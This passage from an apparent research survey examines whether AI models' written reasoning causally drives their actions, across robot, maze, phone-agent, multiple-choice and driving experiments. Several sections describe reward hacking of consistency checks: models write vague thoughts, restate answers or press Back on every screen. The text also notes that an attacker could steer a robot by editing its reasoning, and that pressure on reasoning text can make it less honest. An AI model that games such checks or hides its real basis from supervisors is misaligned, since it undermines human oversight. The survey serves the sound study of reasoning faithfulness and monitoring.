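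Trinh and colleagues wrote a program that replaces every object name in a text with another one. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, to the reasoning text or to neither, and ran 600 episodes of each combination:

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| original | written by the model from the original instruction | 97.3% |
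| original | same, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| names replaced | written by the model from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| names replaced | written by the model from the original instruction | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between the last two rows. The robot had the same false instruction in both, but inserting correct reasoning text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. The text therefore affected the robot's actions and did not merely describe what it was going to do anyway.

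Trinh and colleagues had predicted an even larger effect. Before running the last condition, they registered the hypothesis that the reasoning text, not the instruction, determines which object the robot goes for. If so, success with a correct reasoning text should have been within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It fell 38.0 points short, so they report the prediction as falsified. The instruction evidently matters too, though a conflict between the two may also confuse the model in a way that neither text would alone.

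The size of the rescue is also uncertain because inserting the correct text removes the wrong one, and separating the two effects would require a run with an empty reasoning text. The inserted text reached the model with its opening and closing markers doubled, which Trinh and colleagues checked at only one moment of one task. Neither problem could steer the robot towards the right object, because only the inserted text named it.

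The robot mainly used the text for the name of an object. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes of the stove task in which they had altered the reasoning but not the instruction. In three, the text named something absent from the scene, such as a basket or milk, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it, even though one of the texts said that the knob on the cream cheese needed turning. The robot's actions in these two episodes depended on the text, but a robot that followed the reasoning would have detected that something was wrong.

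The shortcut argument explains part of the difference between the robot and the car. Before the main experiment, Trinh and colleagues replaced object names in the reasoning text on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. Success fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. In the group with the smallest drop, each scene has a single task, so a model can learn the task from the picture, which it can't do in LIBERO-Goal.

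But the instruction in LIBERO-Goal also names the object, so the model didn't need the reasoning text there either. It used the text anyway, which fits the point that a model doesn't necessarily ignore an input that adds nothing. Results differ for other robots. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that paired reasoning texts with unrelated instructions. The model, GraspVLA, did the task in the reasoning text 94.20% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. The study tested a finished model, so its results can't show which part of the training made the text matter.

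When a robot's actions depend on its reasoning, a supervisor can change what it does by correcting that reasoning. In earlier work that Trinh and colleagues describe, a person's corrections raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The same access would let an attacker misdirect the robot without tampering with its instruction or its cameras.

### Training on the wrong reasons

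Developers often add reasons to training data because the model then performs better. Experiments with mazes show why better performance doesn't prove that the model uses the reasons.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. The trace lists every square that the algorithm adds to its list of candidates or finishes examining, with the length of the route to it and an estimate of the distance left. Because the format is exact, a program can replay a model's trace and find any illegal step, such as exploring a wall. The program also rejects a trace if the search leads to a different path from the one the model gave.

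They trained a second set of models on data with the traces shuffled among the mazes. Each example still had a correct path, but the trace before it came from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. They then trained the models further with GRPO.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | matching | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
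| without loops | shuffled | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| random walls | matching | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| random walls | shuffled | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained on paths through the loop-free mazes without any traces got only 10.0% right. Writing a trace therefore helped a lot, and it helped at least as much when the trace was about another maze. A shuffled trace contains no information about the correct path, so the model has to work out the path from the maze itself.

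It is unclear why a useless trace helps at all. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. The group found some support for this by shuffling only a fraction of the traces. Accuracy fell when the fraction was small but recovered once it passed a certain point, as if a mixture of relevant and irrelevant traces were worse than either kind alone. Alternatively, the extra text may let the model do more computation before it answers, so it could work on the real maze in its hidden states while writing about a different one.

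Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that traces and answers are only loosely connected in the models trained on matching traces, because these models sometimes give a correct path after an invalid trace. That seems too strong for loop-free mazes, where 97% of the traces before correct paths were valid, even though a trace can run to thousands of tokens and a single illegal step invalidates it. Their argument is stronger for harder problems. For a model trained on a smaller set, only 51.8% of correct paths through the longest mazes followed a valid trace.

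These results don't show whether the models with matching traces depend on them, since nobody edited a trace to see whether the path changed. Those models may rely heavily on their traces, which could explain why they did worse than the shuffled models on mazes with random walls, because a mistake in a long trace can mislead only a model that uses it. GRPO then raised their accuracy while the share of valid traces nearly halved, as would happen if they were learning to depend on the traces less. The reward covered only the path, so it didn't penalize invalid traces.

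### Penalising a model for ignoring the reason

If imitation doesn't make a model's actions depend on the stated reasons, a developer can add training examples that penalize the model for ignoring them. Wang, Chan and colleagues did this in 2022 with *PINTO*, for multiple-choice questions. A large language model writes a rationale for each option, and a smaller model learns to choose an answer given the rationales. The researchers also corrupt some rationales by hiding or replacing words, and train the smaller model to be less certain when it gets one. A model that ignores rationales would stay just as certain and be penalized. The weakness is that a model could avoid the penalty just by learning to spot damaged text.

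*SCOTT*, which Wang, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, uses fluent text instead. A large model writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and a smaller model learns to give that answer when given that rationale. The same question now has different answers depending on the rationale, so the smaller model can no longer predict the answer from the question alone. The drawback is that it will follow a bad rationale to a bad answer, as the robot did with the cream cheese. It could also pick out the answer the rationale supports without using the argument.

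Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PARC*, applied a similar penalty to robots. Their method, ARC, is based on the idea that earlier reasons were too easy to predict from the image. An ARC trace covers the current state, why it matters, what could follow from it, the effect to aim for, the action that produces that effect, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. In one example, a marker stands on a table beside a pot. The marker has to end up in the pot, so the gripper should approach it without tipping it over, and the task is not yet complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 generated these traces for about 75,000 recorded demonstrations.

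Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on different kinds of reason and measured attention in the part that generates movements. With ordinary plans or subtask labels, this part attended mostly to the images. With ARC traces, it attended much more to the text, especially to the passages linking the current state, the intended effect and the action. They warn that this attention doesn't establish that the movements depend on the text. In their own tests, π0.5 trained only on correct traces changed its movements little when given conflicting traces for the same scene.

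They therefore replaced about 5% of the traces with a paragraph telling the robot not to grasp the object that the demonstration grasps. On these examples, the usual imitation loss is switched off and the model pays

$$L_{\mathrm{cf}} = \max(0,\; m - d)^2$$

where $d$ is the average distance between its predicted movement and the demonstrated one, and the margin $m$ is 0.3. A prediction at a distance of 0.1 costs 0.04, and one at 0.3 or more costs nothing. The advantage is that nobody has to record what the robot should do instead.

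The penalty is limited because it discourages the demonstrated movement without specifying which movement should replace it. The replacement paragraphs all begin with "Do not grasp the", so the model could learn to react to that phrase and still ignore all the causes and effects described in the traces. A *SCOTT*-style version would pair a trace about a different object with a movement towards that object, but it would need a demonstration of that movement.

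The second robot model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already moved differently under conflicting traces without the penalty, and adding it brought no measurable gain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest that the model's larger language component may explain this, with 8 billion parameters against 2 billion in π0.5, though the two models also differ in design and training.

Both robots became much more successful. These are results on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks:

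| Model | Vague instructions, before → after ARC | Specific instructions, before → after ARC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15.2% → 45.1% | 28.1% → 45.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 20.6% → 44.9% | 39.7% → 51.2% |

Given the maze results, a higher success rate is weak evidence that a model uses its reasons. It is stronger evidence that π0.5 with ARC does as well on vague instructions as on specific ones, as we would expect if it were getting the missing details from the trace.

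During operation, however, a separate and much larger model, by default Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the trace from the camera images, because the robots' own language components were less reliable at writing traces than at using them. Some of the gain therefore comes from the second model's understanding of the scene, and the trace works more like a detailed instruction than an account of the robot's own decision. The trace can also be out of date. In one hardware run, the robot received a new trace about once a second while its controller ran 15 times a second. When a new trace is late or badly formatted, the robot continues with the old one.

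## Rewarding agreement between the stated intention and the action

A developer can use reinforcement learning instead of annotated examples, comparing each rationale the model produces with the action that follows and adding a reward when they agree. Much of the interest in such rewards comes from evidence that rewarding only the outcome can make a model's rationales less consistent with its actions.

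### What rewarding only the outcome does to agreement

In the chess experiment, rewarding only the move made the model less likely to choose the move with the highest win rate in its own text. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with multiple-choice questions about videos and images. The researchers used GRPO on 9,200 questions to train a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to write out its reasoning through SFT. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer agreed with the reasoning before it.

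In a separate test, the model answered again with the same video and its earlier reasoning, but with the answer options shuffled. The table also includes ACRE, the researchers' own training method, which adds this test to the reward.

| Measure | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | After SFT and ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with reasoning, MathVista (maths with images) | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
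| Answer agrees with reasoning, MMVU (expert-level video questions) | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME (general video questions) | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two maths benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

GRPO raised average accuracy slightly but lowered the judged agreement by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each of the two benchmarks also found a drop, but of only three responses on one benchmark and two on the other.

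Scores on the shuffling test moved in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues attribute the very low scores after SFT to reasoning that ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, the letter C belongs to a different option, so a model that follows its own text literally will fail, while one that ignores the text and answers from the video again will pass. The test therefore measures whether the answer is tied to an option's letter, and a high score doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

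In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked how often models' reasoning disagreed with their final answers during training. They trained four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on spatial questions, maths and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages. GPT-5 compared the conclusion of the reasoning in each response with the final answer, and responses whose reasoning reached no conclusion counted as mismatches. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the reasoning and the final answer reached different conclusions, the final answer was right more often.

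This last finding suggests why a reward for correct answers can weaken agreement. Suppose a model's reasoning implies the right answer 60% of the time, but answering directly from the image would be right 70% of the time. The reward then favours ignoring the reasoning, though it would favour following it if the figures were reversed.

That could explain why Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, report that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right choice but doesn't take it. Closing this gap raises the reward because the reasoning is better than the action. But the explanation doesn't fit every result. For Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of responses on MMVU combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, while only 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer.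 Many mismatches remained even though the reward strongly favored bringing the model's answers into line with its reasoning.

### A consistency reward for a phone agent

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a consistency reward to the training of a phone agent. The agent, Faithful-Agent, builds on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Each attempt at a step earns

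$$r = \lambda R_{\mathrm{AM}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\mathrm{Cons}}$$

The action-match reward $R_{\mathrm{AM}}$ compares the executed action with a reference action. It is zero if the action type is wrong. If the type is right, the reward for a tap decreases with its distance from the reference point, while a system button has to match exactly.

The consistency reward is $R_{\mathrm{Cons}} = (s+1)/2$, where $s$ is a score from −1 to 1 based on keywords in the rationale. The score is positive if the keywords fit the action and negative if they contradict it, as when the agent writes "go back" and then types. A vague rationale scores about 0, so it gets half the maximum consistency reward. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.85, so full agreement adds at most 0.15 and a vague rationale adds about 0.075.

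The training and test data contain ordinary steps and traps. To make a trap, the researchers alter the screen or the instruction so that the recorded action no longer makes sense. The agent should then abstain, and the reference action for every trap is to press the back or home button. In one example, the user wants to install Microsoft Outlook, but the "Install" button has disappeared from the screen. An unfaithful agent writes that it needs to click "Install" and taps where the button would normally be.

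That agent's action matches its rationale, so it would earn the consistency reward. Its mistake is describing a button that isn't there, which is a failure of groundedness. Success on traps is therefore a poor measure of whether the consistency reward works.

The paper's gains come from several changes, and its ablations let readers separate their effects. "Modified GRPO" is the researchers' own variant of GRPO, the guided advantage estimator named in the title.

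| Training | Success on traps | Success on ordinary steps | Contradictory rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.88% | 60.38% | 59.29% |
| SFT | 71.20% | 60.59% | 27.59% |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding the action | 76.81% | 66.14% | 26.67% |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding action and consistency | 78.29% | 64.36% | 16.31% |
| SFT, then modified GRPO rewarding the action | 78.58% | 66.35% | 22.99% |
| SFT, then modified GRPO rewarding action and consistency | 80.21% | 65.62% | 17.17% |

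Of the 66.3-point rise in trap success, 57.3 points came from SFT on examples of abstaining. Adding the consistency reward contributed about 1.5 points. On a test set of 677 traps and 954 ordinary steps, the model trained with this reward handled 10 or 11 more traps correctly but 17 or 7 fewer ordinary steps, depending on the version of GRPO. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The last column, taken from the appendix, is the paper's only direct measure of consistency. The consistency reward cut contradictions by 10.4 points with ordinary GRPO and by 5.8 with the modified version. However, the same rule supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the agent may partly have learned which words the rule matches. The absolute figures are also doubtful because keyword searches can misclassify free text, as the poker experiment showed.

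SFT trains the model to imitate examples that pair each thought with a fitting action. This reduced contradictions by 31.7 points without any consistency reward, a larger reduction than the reward produced.

### When a contradictory thought still gets reinforced

Adding the two rewards together has a drawback, because a good action can outweigh a contradictory rationale. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a step, with $\lambda = 0.8$ to keep the numbers simple:

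- The right action after a matching thought earns 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.
- The right action after a vague thought earns 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.
- The right action after a contradictory thought earns 0.8.
- A wrong action after a matching thought earns 0.2.

The mean is 0.725 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the advantages are about +0.88, +0.56, +0.24 and −1.69. The contradictory thought has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely. In this group, that advantage would be negative only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.71.

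The result also depends on the other attempts. If all four actions are right and only one thought is contradictory, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the contradictory attempt now gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0 and the others 1. With ordinary GRPO, a small consistency reward therefore has its full effect once the agent acts correctly nearly every time, but it can easily fail to discourage contradictions on steps that the agent still gets wrong.

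Modified GRPO weakens this effect, although the researchers designed it for a different problem. Pressing the back button is either right or wrong, so all the attempts in a group often earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. During ordinary GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. The modified version adds two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before it calculates the mean and standard deviation, then adjusts the scale according to how spread out the rewards are. A group in which every attempt succeeds gets a small positive advantage instead of zero.

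But the imaginary 0 also lowers the mean, which weakens the penalty for contradictory thoughts. The experiments used groups of eight attempts. If all eight actions are right but one thought flatly contradicts its action, then with $\lambda = 0.85$ ordinary GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, while the modified version gives it −0.14. This may be why, when both were trained with the consistency reward, the agent trained with modified GRPO still produced slightly more contradictions than the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

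#### Separate advantages and zero rewards

Cao and colleagues avoid some of this interference by calculating an advantage for each reward separately:

$$A = \alpha\,\frac{r_{\mathrm{task}} - \mu_{\mathrm{task}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{\mathrm{cons}} - \mu_{\mathrm{cons}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{cons}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5 for maths and 0.05 for spatial questions.

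They also gradually shrink the consistency reward in some training runs. Under their formula, this should make almost no difference, because dividing by $\sigma_{\mathrm{cons}}$ cancels any factor that multiplies every consistency reward in a group. The reward would keep its full influence until it fell below the cutoff and switched off.

A stricter option is to give no reward to an attempt whose stated intention contradicts its action. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu et al., 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames. After each attempt, a program compares the numbers in the model's written reasoning with those in its requests. In one contradictory attempt, the model placed the key event near frame 4974 and then requested frames 1400 to 1500. The program also rejects repeated requests and requests that ignore a frame the model has just looked up. An attempt that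 fails any of these checks gets zero reward, even if its final answer is correct.

Applied to the same four attempts as before, the three designs give these advantages:

| Attempt | Rewards added, $\lambda = 0.8$ | Separate advantages, $\beta = 0.5$ | Zero for a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, matching thought | +0.88 | +1.03 | +1.00 |
| Right action, vague thought | +0.56 | +0.43 | +1.00 |
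| Right action, contradictory thought | +0.24 | −0.18 | −1.00 |
| Wrong action, matching thought | −1.69 | −1.28 | −1.00 |

Separate advantages discourage the contradictory thought here only if $\beta$ is above about 0.38. With the 0.05 used for spatial questions, that thought's advantage would be +0.50. A zero reward discourages the contradictory thought most strongly, but treats the vague and matching thoughts the same. It also makes errors by the checking program more harmful. For example, the model could lose the whole reward for a thought that mentions frame 4974 only to rule it out.

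He and colleagues report that their checks improved accuracy, but not how often thoughts and requests contradicted each other with and without the checks. The program also runs when the model is in use. If it finds an inconsistency, it ends the attempt, and the model answers directly from a simpler prompt. Users might therefore see fewer contradictions even if training hadn't made the model more consistent.

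### Scoring by shuffled options or a trained judge

A program can compare frame numbers, but most reasoning doesn't contain anything so easy to match. ACRE avoids reading the reasoning at all. After the model has answered, the method shuffles the options, gives the model its own reasoning again and collects a new answer. It then adds a bonus to the usual reward:

| First and second answers | Bonus |
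|---|---|
| same, both correct | 1.0 |
| different, one correct | 0.9 |
| same, both wrong | 0.3 |
| different, both wrong | 0 |

Changing a correct answer lowers the model's reward by only 0.1, but once every first answer in a group is correct, this may be the only difference in reward left. Total rewards of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the small penalty doesn't prevent the method from working. On MMVU, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 49.8% with GRPO to 74.6% with ACRE.

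ACRE trains on this test, so agreement as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the reward, is more informative. It was 6.2 points higher than with GRPO on MathVista and 3.1 points higher on MMVU. On MMVU, though, ACRE finished only half a point above the model after SFT, so it mainly recovered what GRPO had lost. The gain in video accuracy is less certain. Most of it comes from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, but Huang and colleagues also used that benchmark to compare values for the bonuses. On VideoMME, the gain was 0.3 points. The extra answer raised training time by 24%.

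ACRE works only for multiple-choice questions, so Cao and colleagues trained a judge that can also score open-ended answers. They took about 90,000 of the responses that GPT-5 had labelled, held back a fifth for testing, and used the rest to train ModernBERT, a small language model that classifies text. Given a question and the reasoning, it estimates the probability that the final answer follows, and this probability serves as the consistency reward. Its output matched GPT-5's labels in 87.3% of test cases. For maths, it caught only 75.7% of the mismatched pairs and passed the rest as consistent.

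CORA, the full method, reduced the mismatch rate in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and raised accuracy in 15. The mismatch rate didn't fall in the other three combinations, which all involved the two smallest models. One of these models had a mismatch rate of 100% on a puzzle benchmark before the consistency reward and 99.9% after it. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write reasoning with too little content for the reward to be effective.

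For the largest of the newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also report what the new agreement consisted of:

| Response | MathVision (maths), GRPO → CORA | PuzzleVQA (puzzles), GRPO → CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 9.08% → 15.46% | 62.55% → 73.55% |
| Consistent but wrong | 30.20% → 53.75% | 20.95% → 22.65% |
| Inconsistent but correct | 1.48% → 1.02% | 12.90% → 2.85% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 59.24% → 29.77% | 3.60% → 0.95% |

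Most of the additional consistent responses were correct on the puzzles, but nearly four-fifths were wrong on MathVision. Consistent wrong answers still help readers who check the reasoning, because an error in the text now explains the error in the answer. But they don't help readers who treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

The MathVision figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. The breakdown gives a mismatch rate of 60.7% before CORA and 30.8% after it, while the main results give 15.80% and 8.28%. The breakdown may include responses that the main results leave out because GPT-5 couldn't extract a conclusion from them. If so, much of the improvement on MathVision came from more responses reaching a conclusion.

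When Cao and colleagues added the two rewards together instead of separating their advantages, mismatches almost disappeared on some benchmarks, falling to 0.50% on MathVista. But accuracy was lower than CORA's on all five benchmarks, and lower than with no consistency reward on three. They suspect that late in training, when most answers in a group are equally correct, the consistency score dominates the advantage. The arithmetic of the group with four right actions supports that explanation. In a test on spatial questions, replacing the small judge with GPT-4o-mini also reduced mismatches, from 7.36% to 5.95%, but lowered accuracy from 78.24% to 75.32%.

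### Cheap ways to earn a consistency reward

A consistency reward doesn't specify what should change when the model's stated reasoning and its action disagree. The model can act on its reasoning, as the developer hopes, or it can adjust the reasoning to fit an action it would have chosen anyway. It can also write reasoning that no action could contradict.

Writing vague thoughts is the simplest way for a model to avoid a check on agreement. Faithful-Agent's rule gives a vague thought 0.5, while a specific one gets 1 if the action matches it and 0 if the action clearly contradicts it. An agent that matches its specific thoughts less than half the time would therefore earn more by writing "I should continue with the task". Faithful-Agent doesn't seem to have done this, since the rule rated fewer than 3% of its thoughts as neutral at every stage. FrameThinker's check on thoughts is easier to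 avoid this way, because it has nothing to compare when a thought contains no numbers. CORA's judge should be harder to avoid, because reasoning without a conclusion was labeled inconsistent in its training data.

A model can satisfy that judge by restating its answer instead. Ending any reasoning with a line such as "therefore, the trailer is closer" makes it agree with the answer "trailer". "I will press Back" satisfies Faithful-Agent's rule if the agent then presses the back button. With ACRE, the model only has to name the option's content instead of its letter. When He and colleagues experimented with a reward for taking more turns, the model's thoughts shrank to copies of its actions. That reward didn't depend on consistency, but such copies would pass any comparison between thought and action.

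An agent can also choose actions that are easy to describe. When Faithful-Agent was rewarded for consistency alone ($\lambda = 0$), it chose the right type of action on 98.23% of traps but on only 5.97% of ordinary steps. Since the right action on every trap is a system button, the agent must have been pressing system buttons on almost every screen. Writing "go back" and pressing Back is consistent, and the agent can do it without knowing where anything is on the screen.

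The gains on traps may therefore not reflect a better understanding of the screen, because a consistency reward that nudges the agent towards the back button will improve its trap score regardless. With $\lambda = 0.5$, trap success rose to 82.27% while success on ordinary steps fell to 60.38%, which fits that explanation. At the chosen value of 0.85, there is little sign of this effect. Needless abstaining on ordinary steps fell from 5.24% to 4.78% when the researchers added the consistency reward to ordinary GRPO, and rose from 4.78% to 5.15% with the modified version.

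In one of CORA's own examples, the reasoning changed to fit the answer. The model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Before CORA, it reasoned that the cone looked smaller and was therefore further away, concluded that the trailer was closer, but then gave the correct answer, the cone. After CORA, it gave the same answer and still noted that the cone looked smaller, but now concluded that the cone's "size and position suggest it is closer". Cao and colleagues present this as a corrected step. The conclusion now agrees with the answer, but looking smaller is not a reason to think something is closer.

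In another example, a kangaroo stands inside a circle and a square but outside a triangle. Again the model chose the right option both times. Its first explanation put the kangaroo inside the triangle and outside the circle. The later one described the picture correctly, so here the rationale became grounded as well as consistent. In both examples the answer was right before the reasoning supported it, so neither is evidence that the model had begun to get its answers from its reasoning.

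To find that out, an experimenter would have to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. None of these four papers does this. ACRE's second pass comes closest, but it changes the options, not the reasoning, and the model can still see the video. Senatorov and colleagues ran an editing test on models trained with a consistency reward, and found that the models' answers agreed with their own graphs much more often than they followed an edited graph.

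A developer could make the shortcuts harder by scoring the steps of the reasoning as well as its conclusion, as Kim and colleagues did for chess, or by checking the stated plan against the path that a car or robot actually takes. A stricter check on the text also puts more pressure on what the model writes, which can make it less honest. In the traffic cone example, a supervisor could at least tell from the earlier explanation that something other than the stated reasoning had produced the answer, but could not tell this from the later one.

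## Checking a stated plan against the movement of a car or robot

A program can compare a phone agent's tap with a written plan fairly directly, because the tap has a type and a location. Physical movement is harder to compare. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's driving model of the same name, which outputs a trajectory of 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart, and a short written reason about, for example, slowing down for a pedestrian or keeping to a lane. A program has to convert one into the form of the other before it can compare them.

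### From a list of speeds to a decision

Most checks convert the trajectory into a few labels. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), for example, uses five labels for speed: accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, wait and reverse. Suppose a model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and plans speeds of 8.0, 8.1 and 8.0 metres per second. A check that ignores changes below 0.5 metres per second would label this trajectory "keep speed". The implied action $f(z)$ is "decelerate" but the planned action $a$ is "keep speed", so the pair fails the consistency test.

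The label given to a movement can depend on the cutoff for a change in speed. Speeds of 8.0, 7.8 and 7.6 count as keeping speed with a cutoff of 0.5, but as slowing down with a cutoff of 0.3. Requiring the plan and the movement to have identical labels would be too strict, because a car that stops for a pedestrian has also slowed down. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of driving reasons, therefore accepts a stop when the plan is to decelerate, but flags a car that drives on at normal speed when the plan is to stop. It counts a heading change of more than 25 degrees as a turn.

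Timing causes further false alarms. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared stated intentions with movement in a driving simulator. For Alpamayo-R1, the two agreed 91% of the time when a crossing pedestrian was more than 20 metres away, but only 40% of the time within 10 metres. They attribute this drop to the car braking early, so it was already crawling while its stated intention was still to slow down. A car that has almost stopped can't slow down much more, so the check reports a mismatch that a passenger wouldn't see.

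Some plans can't be checked from the trajectory alone. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that driving reasons often refer to the scene, whereas a trajectory is only a list of positions. To check "yield to the cyclist", a program also needs the cyclist's path.

### Limiting what a reason can contain

NVIDIA's researchers made the comparison easier by restricting the reasons in the training data. In existing datasets, they found reasons that didn't name a decision ("be cautious"), causes that didn't affect the decision ("sunny weather") and events that happened after it. Their dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. It ties each reason to a fixed list of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding to another road user, and eight about direction, such as changing lanes.

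Human annotators work in this order:

1. They take a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, such as braking for the car ahead.
2. They mark the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
3. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and list the objects and conditions that could influence the driver.
4. They watch the next six seconds and pick the driver's first decision about speed and about direction, or "none".
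5. They write a reason that links the decision to causes from step 3, along with any route instruction or traffic rule that applies.

A second annotator checks each example, and auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them. The researchers aim to have people verify about 10% of the data. Models such as GPT-5 label the rest, also using only the first two seconds to find causes.

The closed list prevents vague decisions, and the time limit keeps out hindsight, but neither shows that a listed cause influenced the driver. If a driver brakes with both a pedestrian and a speed bump in view, the annotator has to guess which one mattered. The causes in the dataset are therefore judgements by people or models who already know what the driver did. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 reasons and scored the structured ones 132.8% higher on cause and effect than the free-form ones. Its grades agreed with human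 grades 92% of the time, although a model that both writes and grades reasons may favour its own style.

### Rewarding a trajectory that fits the reason

After SFT on these data, Alpamayo-R1 still named causes that weren't in the scene and planned movements that contradicted its stated reasons. At one stop sign, it wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but in the movement it planned, the car stopped halfway and never moved again.

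The researchers therefore continued with a version of GRPO that used three kinds of reward. For the first, another reasoning model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the annotated one. The second is a consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reason fits the trajectory in both speed and direction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program calculates this reward by converting the trajectory into a sequence of basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and comparing them with the behaviour described in the reason. A reason with no recognisable decision scores 0, whereas the keyword rule for phone agents can reward vagueness. The third reward covers the trajectory itself, including its safety.

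The researchers compared the rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Average distance from the human driver's path | Grade for the reason | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| SFT, then reward for the reason | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| SFT, then reward for reason and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
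| SFT, then reward for reason, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reason produced better-graded reasons, but the trajectories followed them less often. Adding the consistency reward reversed that decline and also brought the trajectories closer to the human driver's path. This is probably because the reason reward moved the text towards the human's decision and the consistency reward moved the trajectory towards the text. The experiment doesn't include the consistency reward on its own, so its separate effect is unknown. The consistency score also appears to use the same matching rule as the consistency reward, which would favour models trained with that reward.

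Close encounters with other road users rose slightly when the researchers added the consistency reward, and fell substantially only with the safety reward.

The paper's main driving results compare a model trained on reasons with one trained only on trajectories, so they are not evidence for the consistency reward. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11% with reasons, and the share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%. The second change amounts to about one scenario and is well within the margins of error. On difficult recorded scenes, training on reasons reduced the prediction error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, whereas reasons made almost no difference to planning in the DriveMind experiments.

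Like a phone agent, a driving model can earn this reward by changing its words. In *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for driving through roadworks declares a basic movement along with its trajectory. After SFT, 19.8% of the declarations didn't match the trajectory, mostly because the model declared a steer to the left or right but planned to go straight. A consistency reward raised agreement to 100%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model changed its steering or its declarations.

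#### Whether the car follows its text

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the car's movement depends on the stated reasons by replacing them while the model drove. They used Alpamayo 1.5, a successor trained with reinforcement learning to make its movements fit its reasons. On an empty road, they inserted a reason to brake for a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own text. Reinserting the model's own text didn't change its predictions, so the insertion itself didn't cause the braking.

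The effects on predicted movement were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, and Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the Alpamayo-R1 model they tested had only supervised fine-tuning. But Nguyen and colleagues say version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

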